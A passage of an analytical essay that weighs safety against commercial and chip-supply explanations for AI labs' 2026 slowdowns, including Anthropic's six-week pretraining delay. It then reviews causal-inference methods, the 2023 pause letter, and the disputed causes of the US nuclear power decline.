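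Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic was considering a new release before its initial public offering (IPO) to counter Astra's success, a week after Amodei had asked everyone to slow down. Such a release wouldn't necessarily conflict with his request, because releasing a finished model doesn't require a company to develop the next one faster. One source also said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety before deciding. Still, the report suggests that competition and the IPO influenced Anthropic's plans. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, about ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following week. It is not publicly known whether Fable 5.2 was the model the sources meant.

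Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did better by that standard when Altman said on 12 September that the company would not go public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. But OpenAI had less to give up by waiting, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* had described it as being at an earlier stage of going public than Anthropic.

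Commercial interest predicts the opposition to Amodei's call at least as well as it predicts the support. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) named Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the main dissenter. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down. This doesn't show that Huang was insincere, and Anthropic's interests don't show that Amodei was either.

### The six-week delay

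On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which describes a delay of "at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, so any effect on the model's release would come months later. Some headlines wrongly called this a pause in the release.

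Little of the delay had happened when Amodei announced it. If it lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, pretraining was due to begin on 20 November at the earliest, so the delay was at most ten days old at the announcement. If pretraining had been due on 1 November, the delay would have to last almost nine weeks to reach January.

The reassignment of staff is the best evidence that safety changed the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were being moved. A company waiting for chips might lend its pretraining staff to the security team, but it would want them back when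 the chips arrived. The transfers are weaker evidence against a commercial motive, because securing the model weights also protects Anthropic's product from theft. Amodei also didn't say how many people remained on the teams that build the models, so it is unclear how much development capacity Anthropic gave up.

The 14-day waiting period, during which Anthropic won't use a new frontier model to improve its successors, is also hard to explain by a lack of chips, because it slows research slightly whether or not chips are plentiful. But it is an experiment, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. A company hoping to influence that law might adopt a short waiting period to show that the idea works.

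Anthropic's promise to extend the delay if necessary is consistent with every explanation for the delay. It requires nothing of the company until January, and a company whose chips were late would also have had reason to make it.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. If so, Anthropic deserves credit for acting before something went wrong, as Roon had asked. But the decision is harder to check than the summer pauses, when outsiders could compare the companies' actions with dated incidents. Nolan reported rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though some experts thought the claims overblown. Amodei's denial doesn't rule this out, because a breakthrough isn't an incident. If the rumours were true, the delay could still have been for safety, but Amodei would have left out the main reason.

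#### Late chips, or a gap in the schedule

Anthropic was short of compute for much of 2026, so its hardware may not have been ready in November. No public evidence shows whether the chips for this run were late or already installed and available. Archimedes, a LessWrong commenter, suggested that Anthropic might instead have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for their later training, "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause".

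The natural-cycle explanation is plausible, because Anthropic had an unreleased model in August and a new release in November. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for continuing to race. That is a good argument against an invented delay, but it is weaker if the delay was real and also convenient. Employees would have nothing to expose if the company postponed a run when it had plenty of other work for the chips.

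#### A lead, an IPO and a rising share price

The wish to protect a lead doesn't explain well why a company would delay on its own, because rivals can use the time to catch up. It better explains the rest of Amodei's essay, which asked for laws that would slow those rivals too. A voluntary delay might make that request more persuasive. Another LessWrong commenter was suspicious because the six-week delay would end close to the start of the new Congress.

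The delay may also have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than a delay usually would. RogerDearnaley, who defended the company in the same discussion, thought that Chinese developers were falling behind and that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems in the autumn. If he is right, the safety concern may have changed the decision only because competition had eased. The same concern might not have caused a delay in September, when Astra was winning customers from Anthropic.

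Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Lotz noted that the company had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. The rise would suggest that the delay was meant as publicity for a newly listed company only if managers had expected it when they made the decision, and a company that postpones its next product would normally expect its shares to fall.

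The rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors either believed Amodei or thought that six weeks didn't matter much, since those who suspected missing chips or a failed training run would probably have sold. The evidence is weak because newly listed shares often move sharply, and an opening price doesn't show whether the gain lasted or how much of it came from a rise in the whole market. Investors were also reacting to the proposed laws in the essay, and perhaps to the encryption rumours.

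The IPO is a stronger explanation if Anthropic decided on the delay before it sold the shares, because a later decision can't have been meant to help the sale. "Recently" could mean before or after the sale.

#### What critics and defenders made of it

Anthropic was under pressure from safety campaigners as well as from investors. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had publicly stated that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If outside advocacy influenced any part of the announcement, it was most likely the waiting period, which responds to the protesters' complaint more directly than the pretraining delay does.

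Amodei argued that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but added that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. That mixed record is a reason to judge each decision on its own evidence.

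On that evidence, safety was probably a real reason for the delay, because the staff transfers and the waiting period make little sense if Anthropic was only waiting for hardware. Whether safety accounts for all six weeks is much less certain. Showing that would require Anthropic's original schedule, the date of the decision, delivery records for the chips, and a record of how the chips were used in the meantime, none of which Anthropic has published. In September, Amodei conceded a similar problem with the company's safety reports, saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

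### Did the frontier slow down?

Some people thought in August that AI development had slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, but that a White House plan to vet models before wide release could have a similar effect. The summer training pauses can't explain much of that quiet period, because a training pause takes time to delay a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after it described its pause.

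OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was in the best position to know, but it also wanted credit for caution. Any lost weeks would have affected later models, such as the November models that took the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those models might have arrived earlier or been better without the pauses, but a delay of a few weeks is too small to see on the index.

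Other companies could have made up for the delay by overtaking the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not announced training pauses by early September, but they would have needed to pass both leaders within weeks to keep frontier progress on schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic were best placed to take advantage of each other's pauses, but both were holding some work back in the summer. The frontier may therefore have lost a little time, though probably less than either company did, since much of their research continued.

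Anthropic's six-week delay is different because OpenAI had not announced a matching one. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have come out on 1 June 2027 and now comes out on 13 July. If OpenAI releases an equally capable model on 15 June, the frontier reaches that level two weeks late instead of six. If OpenAI releases it in May, Anthropic's delay doesn't slow the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities. The median result was two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues while the run waits, so pretraining that starts in January can use methods that staff developed in December. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, a view that might incline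 someone to find Anthropic's step inadequate. Even so, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for the world to gain the full six weeks.

The waiting period could matter more. Lifland estimated that applying the 14-day version throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule applies from January 2027 to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic has promised only a trial of the 14-day wait, and only after models that it judges to have advanced the frontier.

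## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Lifland's estimates came from a model of how AI research works, so they depend on that model's assumptions. Economists and epidemiologists more often estimate a counterfactual from data on what happened before an event, or in places the event didn't affect. These methods don't rely on anyone's stated reasons, which helps when a company may be misreporting its own. But researchers developed them for subjects with plentiful data, such as hospital admissions and regional economies, while frontier AI has only a handful of companies.

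### Comparing a trend with its own past

Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use the ban to explain interrupted time series analysis. The analyst fits a trend to the data from before an event, then extends it to estimate what would have happened without the event. The data were monthly hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, covering 36 months before the ban and 23 after. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than the earlier trend predicted.

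The basic equation, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) later corrected it, is:

Outcome = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − t₀)X

Here t is time, t₀ is the date of the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the old trend, β₂ a jump or drop, and β₃ a change in slope. A six-week training pause should show up in β₂ and pacing in β₃. The analyst has to choose which pattern to expect, and how soon it should appear, before looking at the results. Someone who tries several patterns and keeps the one that fits best may mistake random variation for an effect.

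The method works best when the outcome responds quickly or after a known delay. Heart attacks were a good choice because the immediate risk from smoke fades soon after exposure ends. The method would have worked badly for lung cancer, which develops after a long delay that varies from person to person. AI benchmark scores have a similar problem, because outsiders rarely know when a delayed model would otherwise have come out.

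Other events at about the same time can also mislead the analyst. Italian hospitals had been adopting a new test for heart attacks since 2000, which could have changed the number of cases they recorded. In the summer of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, the employees' letter and OpenAI's warning about Astra all came within about three weeks, so a break in the trend that summer would not have shown which of them contributed to it.

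One remedy is to add a second outcome that the event should not have affected. Suppose a company stops training AI agents for safety reasons but keeps working on a speech recognition system. If progress slows on both, a chip shortage is a likely explanation. If it slows only on agents, the safety pause is the more likely explanation. This comparison needs only one company, but it fails if the company moves its idle chips and staff to speech recognition.

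### Comparing one company with another

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate what would have changed anyway. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. To estimate the effect on insurance coverage, an analyst takes the change in coverage in the states that expanded Medicaid and subtracts the change in the states that didn't.

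Suppose Company D pauses some of its training for safety. Its models improve by 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in the six months before the pause and by 4 in the six months after. Over the same two periods, the models of a rival that didn't pause improve by 5 points and then 6. Company D's improvement fell by 3 points while the rival's rose by 1, so the pause reduced Company D's improvement by an estimated 4 points.

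This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the pause Company D's improvement would also have risen by 1 point. The two companies don't need to be equally good or to improve at the same rate, but whatever else changed must have affected both equally. This assumption is doubtful for AI companies. A chip shortage hurts a company with weak supply contracts more than one that makes its own chips, and a new research method may help only the company that discovered it. Analysts usually check whether the trends were parallel before the pause, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences, and with two companies and a few models each, they would miss most of them.

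### Building a comparison from several companies

When no single comparison is close enough, an analyst can combine several. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected income per person in West Germany. The study compared West Germany with a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). These weights made the average resemble West Germany before reunification, so its later path could be used to estimate what West German income per person would have been without reunification.

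The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. These constraints prevent the analyst from extrapolating beyond the available data, but they also make the method hard to apply to the leading AI company. If the leader scores 160 on the ECI and its rivals score 150, 152 and 155, no weighted average of the rivals can reach 160. An analyst could match rates of improvement instead of scores, but the same problem arises if the leader is also improving fastest.

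Analysts usually check the result with a placebo test. They pretend that each comparison country in turn was the one that reunified, repeat the calculation, and see whether the gap for the real case is unusually large. With one paused company and four rivals, there are only five gaps to compare. Even if the pause had no effect, the paused company would have a one in five chance of showing the largest gap. To meet the conventional standard of one in twenty, the analyst would need 19 rivals.

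*Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) also recommends repeating the analysis with a false date for the event. If the analysis shows a slowdown in a month when the company changed nothing, the method isn't reliable enough to detect the effect of a real pause.

### Few companies that react to each other

Standard statistical tests can be badly wrong when an event affects only one company, however many others there are to compare it with. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated an event that had no effect, using 100 unaffected units. A common test that should have wrongly detected an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time when the event reached one unit, and 15% when it reached five. With only one affected unit, the test can't measure how much that unit would have varied by itself, and in effect treats that variation as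 zero.

Methods designed for a single case estimate the paused company's random variation from other companies or from earlier periods. Using other companies assumes that they all have similar amounts of random variation, while using earlier periods assumes that the paused company still varies about as much as it did before. Neither assumption is safe when a company releases only a few major models a year and may have changed how it trains them.

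A bigger difficulty is that rivals react to the event. All three designs need an estimate of what would have happened without it, and a rival that has responded to it no longer provides one. Suppose Company D's rival improved by 6 points instead of 5 only because it rented the chips that Company D left idle. The pause then reduced Company D's improvement by 3 points, so the estimate of 4 is too high. If the same incident had instead frightened the rival, and it improved by only 3 points instead of 5, the estimate would be 1 point, which is too low.

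Statisticians have partial solutions for cases where an event also affects the comparison units. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) proposes a method that works if more than half of the comparison units are unaffected, even if nobody knows which ones. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) can keep affected units in the comparison, but the analyst has to identify them in advance, and at least one unit must be unaffected. There may be no unaffected unit among frontier AI companies. In September 2026, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. If they all did, none could serve as an unaffected comparison for estimating what would have happened without the breach.

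Companies may also react to an event before it happens. If they expect a law to limit large training runs from January, they may rush to start runs in December. January would then have unusually few new runs, even if the law only changed when runs started. Abadie suggests moving the start of the analysis back to before anyone could have anticipated the event, so that the December rush counts as part of the law's effect. This is easier for a law with a public history than for a pause that managers discussed privately for months.

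### What the 2023 letter changed

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter is easier to test than most calls to slow down because it specified a six-month pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The six months ran from 22 March to 22 September 2023. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute later suggested using the total compute in a training run as a proxy. The letter also called for a pause that outsiders could verify, though Fortune (2023) noted that it did not explain how.

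The table compares GPT-4 with the largest known models that followed it in 2023, using compute estimates from Epoch AI:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | 1.05 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 22 November 2023 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 6 December 2023 | 2.4 |

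No known model with more training compute than GPT-4 came out during the six months, but this doesn't show that companies complied, because the letter asked them to stop training such models, not to stop releasing them. At least one probably continued. Google (2023) said at its developer conference in May that Gemini was "still in training". It planned several sizes and did not say which it was training, but it announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra only 75 days after the six months ended. To comply with the letter, Google would have had to start and largely finish training that model in those 75 days.

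OpenAI is a harder case. Altman said at an event in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Gizmodo. In May he told a Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI may still have trained other models. GPT-4 Turbo's estimated compute is slightly higher than GPT-4's, but the difference is much smaller than the likely error in the estimates.

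#### Why OpenAI might have waited anyway

OpenAI was short of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Altman told the Senate that the company would love people to use its product less "because we don't have enough GPUs" (Rappler, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he had also told a private meeting in London that the shortage was delaying OpenAI's short-term plans. That report relied on a participant's blog post that was later removed at OpenAI's request, but it is consistent with what Altman said in public.

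The company had also only just finished GPT-4. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023), Altman said OpenAI had held back GPT-4's release for more than six months. If GPT-4's successor had needed as much testing, OpenAI could not have trained and released it between March and September, even with unlimited chips. The lack of new releases in those months is therefore almost no evidence about whether the letter had an effect. Any effect would have shown up later, in the models that companies would otherwise have been training that summer.

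OpenAI also had a technical reason to wait. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes Altman as saying in April that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. OpenAI's first model with about three times GPT-4's estimated compute was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. That was almost two years after GPT-4, a gap that a request for a six-month pause does not explain well.

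However, The Decoder (2023) noted that Altman's denial conflicted with a February Morgan Stanley analysis, which said OpenAI had started training GPT-5. If both were right, OpenAI must have stopped between February and April, the period in which the letter appeared. The bank was more likely wrong. Altman said that an early version of the letter had made the same mistake, and called it "sort of silly" for that reason. If OpenAI had stopped because of the letter, he could have taken credit for listening to it.

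#### Trying the statistical designs

An interrupted time series would provide little evidence. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year implies that a model with 2.4 times GPT-4's compute should have appeared about six and a half months after GPT-4 (ln 2.4 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.54 years), at the end of September 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra about ten weeks after that. But Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would move the expected date by almost six months in either direction. GPT-4 was also an unusually large step forward, so a trend starting from it will make the next model look late.

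Smaller developers are the natural comparison group for difference-in-differences, because they faced the same chip market and the letter did not ask them to stop. But they were far behind and catching up, so their training runs would probably have grown faster than OpenAI's even without the letter. The analysis would then wrongly attribute that difference to the letter.

Comparing Google with OpenAI is more informative, though two companies are too few for a statistical test. Both received the same request in the same week. Google, which designs its own AI chips, kept training, while OpenAI, which was complaining about a GPU shortage, said it had no plans to train GPT-5. We would expect this if chips mattered more than the letter. But the companies differed in other ways too, since Google was behind and had more reason to hurry. AIwire (2023) also reported that Google would not say whether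 it was using its newest chips to train Gemini.

The letter's direct effect on frontier training was therefore probably close to zero. Its organizer, Max Tegmark, seems to have expected this. Six months after the letter, he said in The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept companies from stopping, and that the letter had never been likely to stop them. The letter may still have affected what politicians and the public thought, and so may have helped later efforts to slow AI down, but we can't test that with training records from 2023.

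### Breaking a slowdown into its inputs

Decomposition asks a more modest question than the statistical designs: which of the things that go into AI development slowed down? The compute used for training is the product of three inputs:

Training compute = spending on compute × share of compute given to training × compute per dollar

Because the inputs multiply, so do their growth rates. Suppose the training compute of a frontier company has been growing fivefold a year, and growth then falls to threefold:

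| | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Fall in logarithm | Share of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.5× | 1.8× | 0.33 | 64% |
| Share given to training | 1.2× | 1.0× | 0.18 | 36% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.67× | 1.67× | 0 | 0% |
| Training compute | 5× | 3× | 0.51 | 100% |

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the falls in the three inputs add up to the total. Spending contributes ln(2.5/1.8) ≈ 0.33, which is 64% of 0.51. Without logarithms, each input's contribution depends on which input the analyst changes first. Reducing spending growth first lowers the growth of training compute from 5 to 3.6, which attributes 70% of the slowdown to spending. Reducing the training share first attributes 58% to spending. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, also gives 64%.

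After a year at the lower rate, the company would be almost four months behind its old trend, because training compute that grows fivefold a year triples in about eight months.

This calculation shows which inputs slowed but not why. Spending growth might have fallen because investors refused to provide more money, because a supplier couldn't deliver the chips, or because the board, frightened by a new model, cancelled a data center. The training share might have stopped growing because customers needed the chips, or because monitoring for dangerous behaviour used more of them. Safety could therefore explain both changes, only one of them, or neither.

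The unchanged growth in compute per dollar is weak evidence against a chip shortage. If a shortage had raised chip prices, each dollar would have bought less compute, so this growth should have slowed. But if a supplier rationed its chips at stable prices, as TSMC has tried to do, compute per dollar would be unaffected and spending would fall instead. The shortage would then look the same as a loss of confidence among investors.

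Published estimates of growth in training costs disagree. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2 times a year, close to the measured fivefold rate. But an older Epoch AI page, *Data on AI Models*, puts growth in training cost at 2.4 times a year. The two cost estimates differ by more than the entire fall in spending growth in the example. An analyst who used one for the years before a suspected slowdown and the other for the years after could create a false slowdown or hide a real one.

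Whether growth appears to have slowed also depends on which company is measured. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If both had been growing fourfold before, OpenAI would have slowed, but the frontier as a whole might not have.

### Recession or cheap gas?

Climate researchers have argued over this kind of decomposition. US carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 11% between 2007 and 2013. The fall began with a deep recession, when people bought less and factories made less. But many people credited the boom in cheap natural gas, which replaced coal in power stations and emits less carbon dioxide for the same energy.

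*Drivers of the US CO2 emissions 1997–2013* (Feng, Davis and colleagues, 2015) divided the change in emissions among six factors, including the volume of goods and services people consumed, the mix of fuels, and the structure of production (the materials and other inputs that industries used). It concluded that the recession was the main cause and the change in fuels a comparatively minor one. *Reassessing the contribution of natural gas to US CO2 emission reductions* (Kotchen and Mansur, 2016) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same results.

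The main difference was the period. Feng and colleagues emphasized results for two years at a time, and most of the fall came in the first two. Kotchen and Mansur looked at all six years together. The table shows each factor's share of the reductions, leaving out factors that pushed emissions up:

| Factor | 2007–2009 | 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower consumption | 53% | 25% |
| Structure of production | 30% | 40% |
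| Mix of fuels | 17% | 29% |
| Energy intensity and types of goods consumed | None | 6% |

Consumption fell sharply in the recession and then partly recovered, while the change in fuels continued, so consumption's share is smaller over the longer period. A recession's effect can reverse quickly. *Carbon and energy intensity of the USA and Germany*, which uses a related logarithmic method, shows that changes in income reduced German emissions by about 25 million tonnes in 2008–2009 and raised them by about 19 million the next year.

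Kotchen and Mansur stressed that emissions had not returned to their old level after the economy recovered. In *Reply to ‘Reassessing the contribution of natural gas’* (2016), Feng and colleagues answered that nearly all the fall had happened by 2009, and that the recession probably also caused much of the change in the structure of production. They added that renewable energy accounted for 47% of the fall in emissions per unit of electricity, which reduced gas's share of the total to roughly 15%.

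The two sides disagreed less about gas than these percentages suggest. The change in fuels lowered emissions by 4.4% of their 2007 level, and gas accounts for about 2.3% after renewables are taken out. Kotchen and Mansur calculate about 2.9% from the emissions of coal and gas power stations, and their estimates from fuel prices range from 2.1% to 4.3%. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether an effect of that size was large, and whether to explain the initial fall or the lower level that lasted.

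Neither decomposition shows what emissions would have been without cheap gas. Feng and colleagues suggested that power companies might then have built more wind and solar plants, in which case gas made less difference than its share implies. The estimates from fuel prices come closer to a counterfactual because they are based on how power stations responded when gas became cheaper relative to coal, but they don't include the plants that companies might have built if gas had stayed expensive.

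The choice of dates could matter just as much for AI. Suppose a company stops most of its training for two months in the summer for safety reasons, then returns training to its old share, while its spending grows a little more slowly all year. A decomposition of the summer quarter would attribute most of the slowdown to the training share, while a comparison of December with the previous December would attribute all of it to spending.

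## Disputed slowdowns in nuclear power, supersonic flight and treaties

Scholars have argued for decades about whether safety concerns or economics held back older technologies. Grace lists nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns appear to have drastically slowed. Researchers have order dates, published costs and more than a hundred US reactors to compare, far more evidence than anyone has for AI, but they still disagree about what slowed nuclear power.

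### Why US utilities stopped ordering reactors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Many people date the decline of American nuclear power from that accident, but the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that orders had collapsed four years earlier:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
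| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, 53 of them before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) use these early cancellations to argue that the industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet. But the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered years before. The accident can't have caused the collapse in orders, though it may have prevented a later recovery.

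The dates rule out this accident, but other safety concerns could still have contributed to the fall in orders, because protest and stricter rules came early enough. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, describes the 1971 Calvert Cliffs court ruling, which forced the Atomic Energy Commission to change its licensing procedures to comply with a new environmental law and created a backlog of licences. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how citizens' groups and ambitious politicians broke up the alliance of utilities, regulators and a congressional committee that had controlled nuclear policy.

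Slower growth in electricity demand also contributed to the slowdown in nuclear power. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts demand growth at 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Over ten years, demand would double at the old rate but rise by only 29% at the new one. A utility that had ordered enough plants to meet a doubling therefore had far too many on the way. According to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of worsening finances and lower demand forecasts.

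Interest rates explain less of the early fall in orders. Koomey and Hultman note in their post *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. The peak came too late to affect orders in 1975, but it made unfinished reactors much more expensive to finance.

### Coal plants as a comparison

Coal plants help separate general economic trouble from problems specific to nuclear power, because the same utilities built both. Between 1972 and 1983, utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between those completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Coal plant construction times barely changed, going from 58 months to about 60. Reactors licensed in 1966 took about 60 months to build,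 but those licensed between 1971 and 1974 took an average of 120.

Utilities delayed some reactors because they no longer needed the power, but reactors without such delays took only about ten months less to build on average. Weak demand therefore explains little of the longer construction times.

The coal comparison has two weaknesses. Reactors took longer to build than coal plants and cost more upfront, so the same fall in demand or rise in interest rates would hurt them more. Rules for coal plants also became stricter, and in Benson's data, plants with equipment to remove sulphur dioxide cost about 43% more. Subtracting the rise in coal costs from the rise in nuclear costs would therefore remove some of the effect of regulation along with the effect of the economy.

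### What Three Mile Island did to costs

The accident came too late to explain the fall in orders, but it could have raised the cost of reactors under construction. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked, describes costs and construction times as exploding for US plants under construction at the time of the accident. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the median cost of those plants that were finished was 2.8 times that of earlier US reactors, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long.

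Part of that gap comes from how the comparison sorts reactors. Suppose two reactors were started in 1971, and one took seven years to build while the other took twelve for reasons unrelated to the accident. The second would fall in the "after" group simply because it was slow. The Office of Technology Assessment avoided this problem by grouping plants by the date of their construction permits. Costs were also rising before the accident. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a 190% increase among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before it. We would therefore expect the later reactors to have cost more even without Three Mile Island.

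Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that Lovering and her coauthors used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. They also argued that the accident's importance was easy to exaggerate. But including interest would probably increase the accident's measured effect on costs, because new rules lengthened construction and so added to interest payments. Koomey and colleagues accept this. The two sides disagree more about whether the accident explains the industry's decline than about whether it raised costs.

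Koomey points to cost increases in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had a comparable accident. This suggests that costs can rise without one. The main counterexample is South Korea, where the nuclear utility reported steadily falling costs, but nobody has independently audited its figures.

### How safety rules become costs

A utility that cancels a reactor because it has become too expensive is making an economic decision, but safety rules may have caused the expense. A typical reactor planned in 1971 needed about 2,000 feet of electric cable per megawatt of capacity, while eight reactors due in 1982–85 needed about 5,000. New earthquake rules meant using shock-absorbing pipe supports that cost thousands of dollars instead of ones that cost a few hundred. Documenting the quality of structural steel could double or triple its price.

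Safety delays also cost more when interest rates are high. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, taking twelve years instead of eight to build a reactor raises its real cost by about 6% if interest is 3% above inflation, and by about 10% if it is 5% above. The extra four percentage points arise only when the delay and the higher rate occur together, so assigning them to either cause alone would be arbitrary. Weak demand could also interact with safety rules, because a utility that postponed a reactor when it had enough electricity might still have been building it when the new rules arrived in 1979.

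*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of one standard reactor design into 61 accounts and found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the increase from 1976 to 1987. It also examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. On-site safety inspection and similar disruptions to the work caused about 30% of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Research and redesign caused about another 30%, and the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that regulators had not ordered.

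The 30% attributed to safety includes only safety's most direct effects. The steel shell became five times thicker in the newer design, partly because the reactor can now cool itself in an emergency without an operator. Eash-Gates and colleagues count the thicker shell as research and redesign, but it could reasonably count as safety, and they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. The containment building accounts for only a few per cent of a plant's cost, so these shares may not apply to the rest of the plant.

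Two other comparisons help show how much of the rise in reactor costs regulation can explain. Florida Power & Light built two reactors at St. Lucie that were meant to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. The second, finished in 1983, cost about 50% more after inflation than the first, finished in 1976, and regulation could plausibly explain most of that increase. But among reactors due in the mid-1980s, all under the same federal regulator, the most expensive cost over four times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest. Federal rules alone can't explain that gap, some of which came from differences in labour costs and in the utilities' experience.

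Koomey argues that some of the stricter rules were justified, and that the spending they required may be a cost of the technology itself rather than of safety concern. Without those rules, utilities might have built cheaper reactors, had more accidents and then closed the reactors. Anyone who estimates what nuclear power would have cost without safety rules has to decide whether those accidents would have happened.

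### How much did protesters matter?

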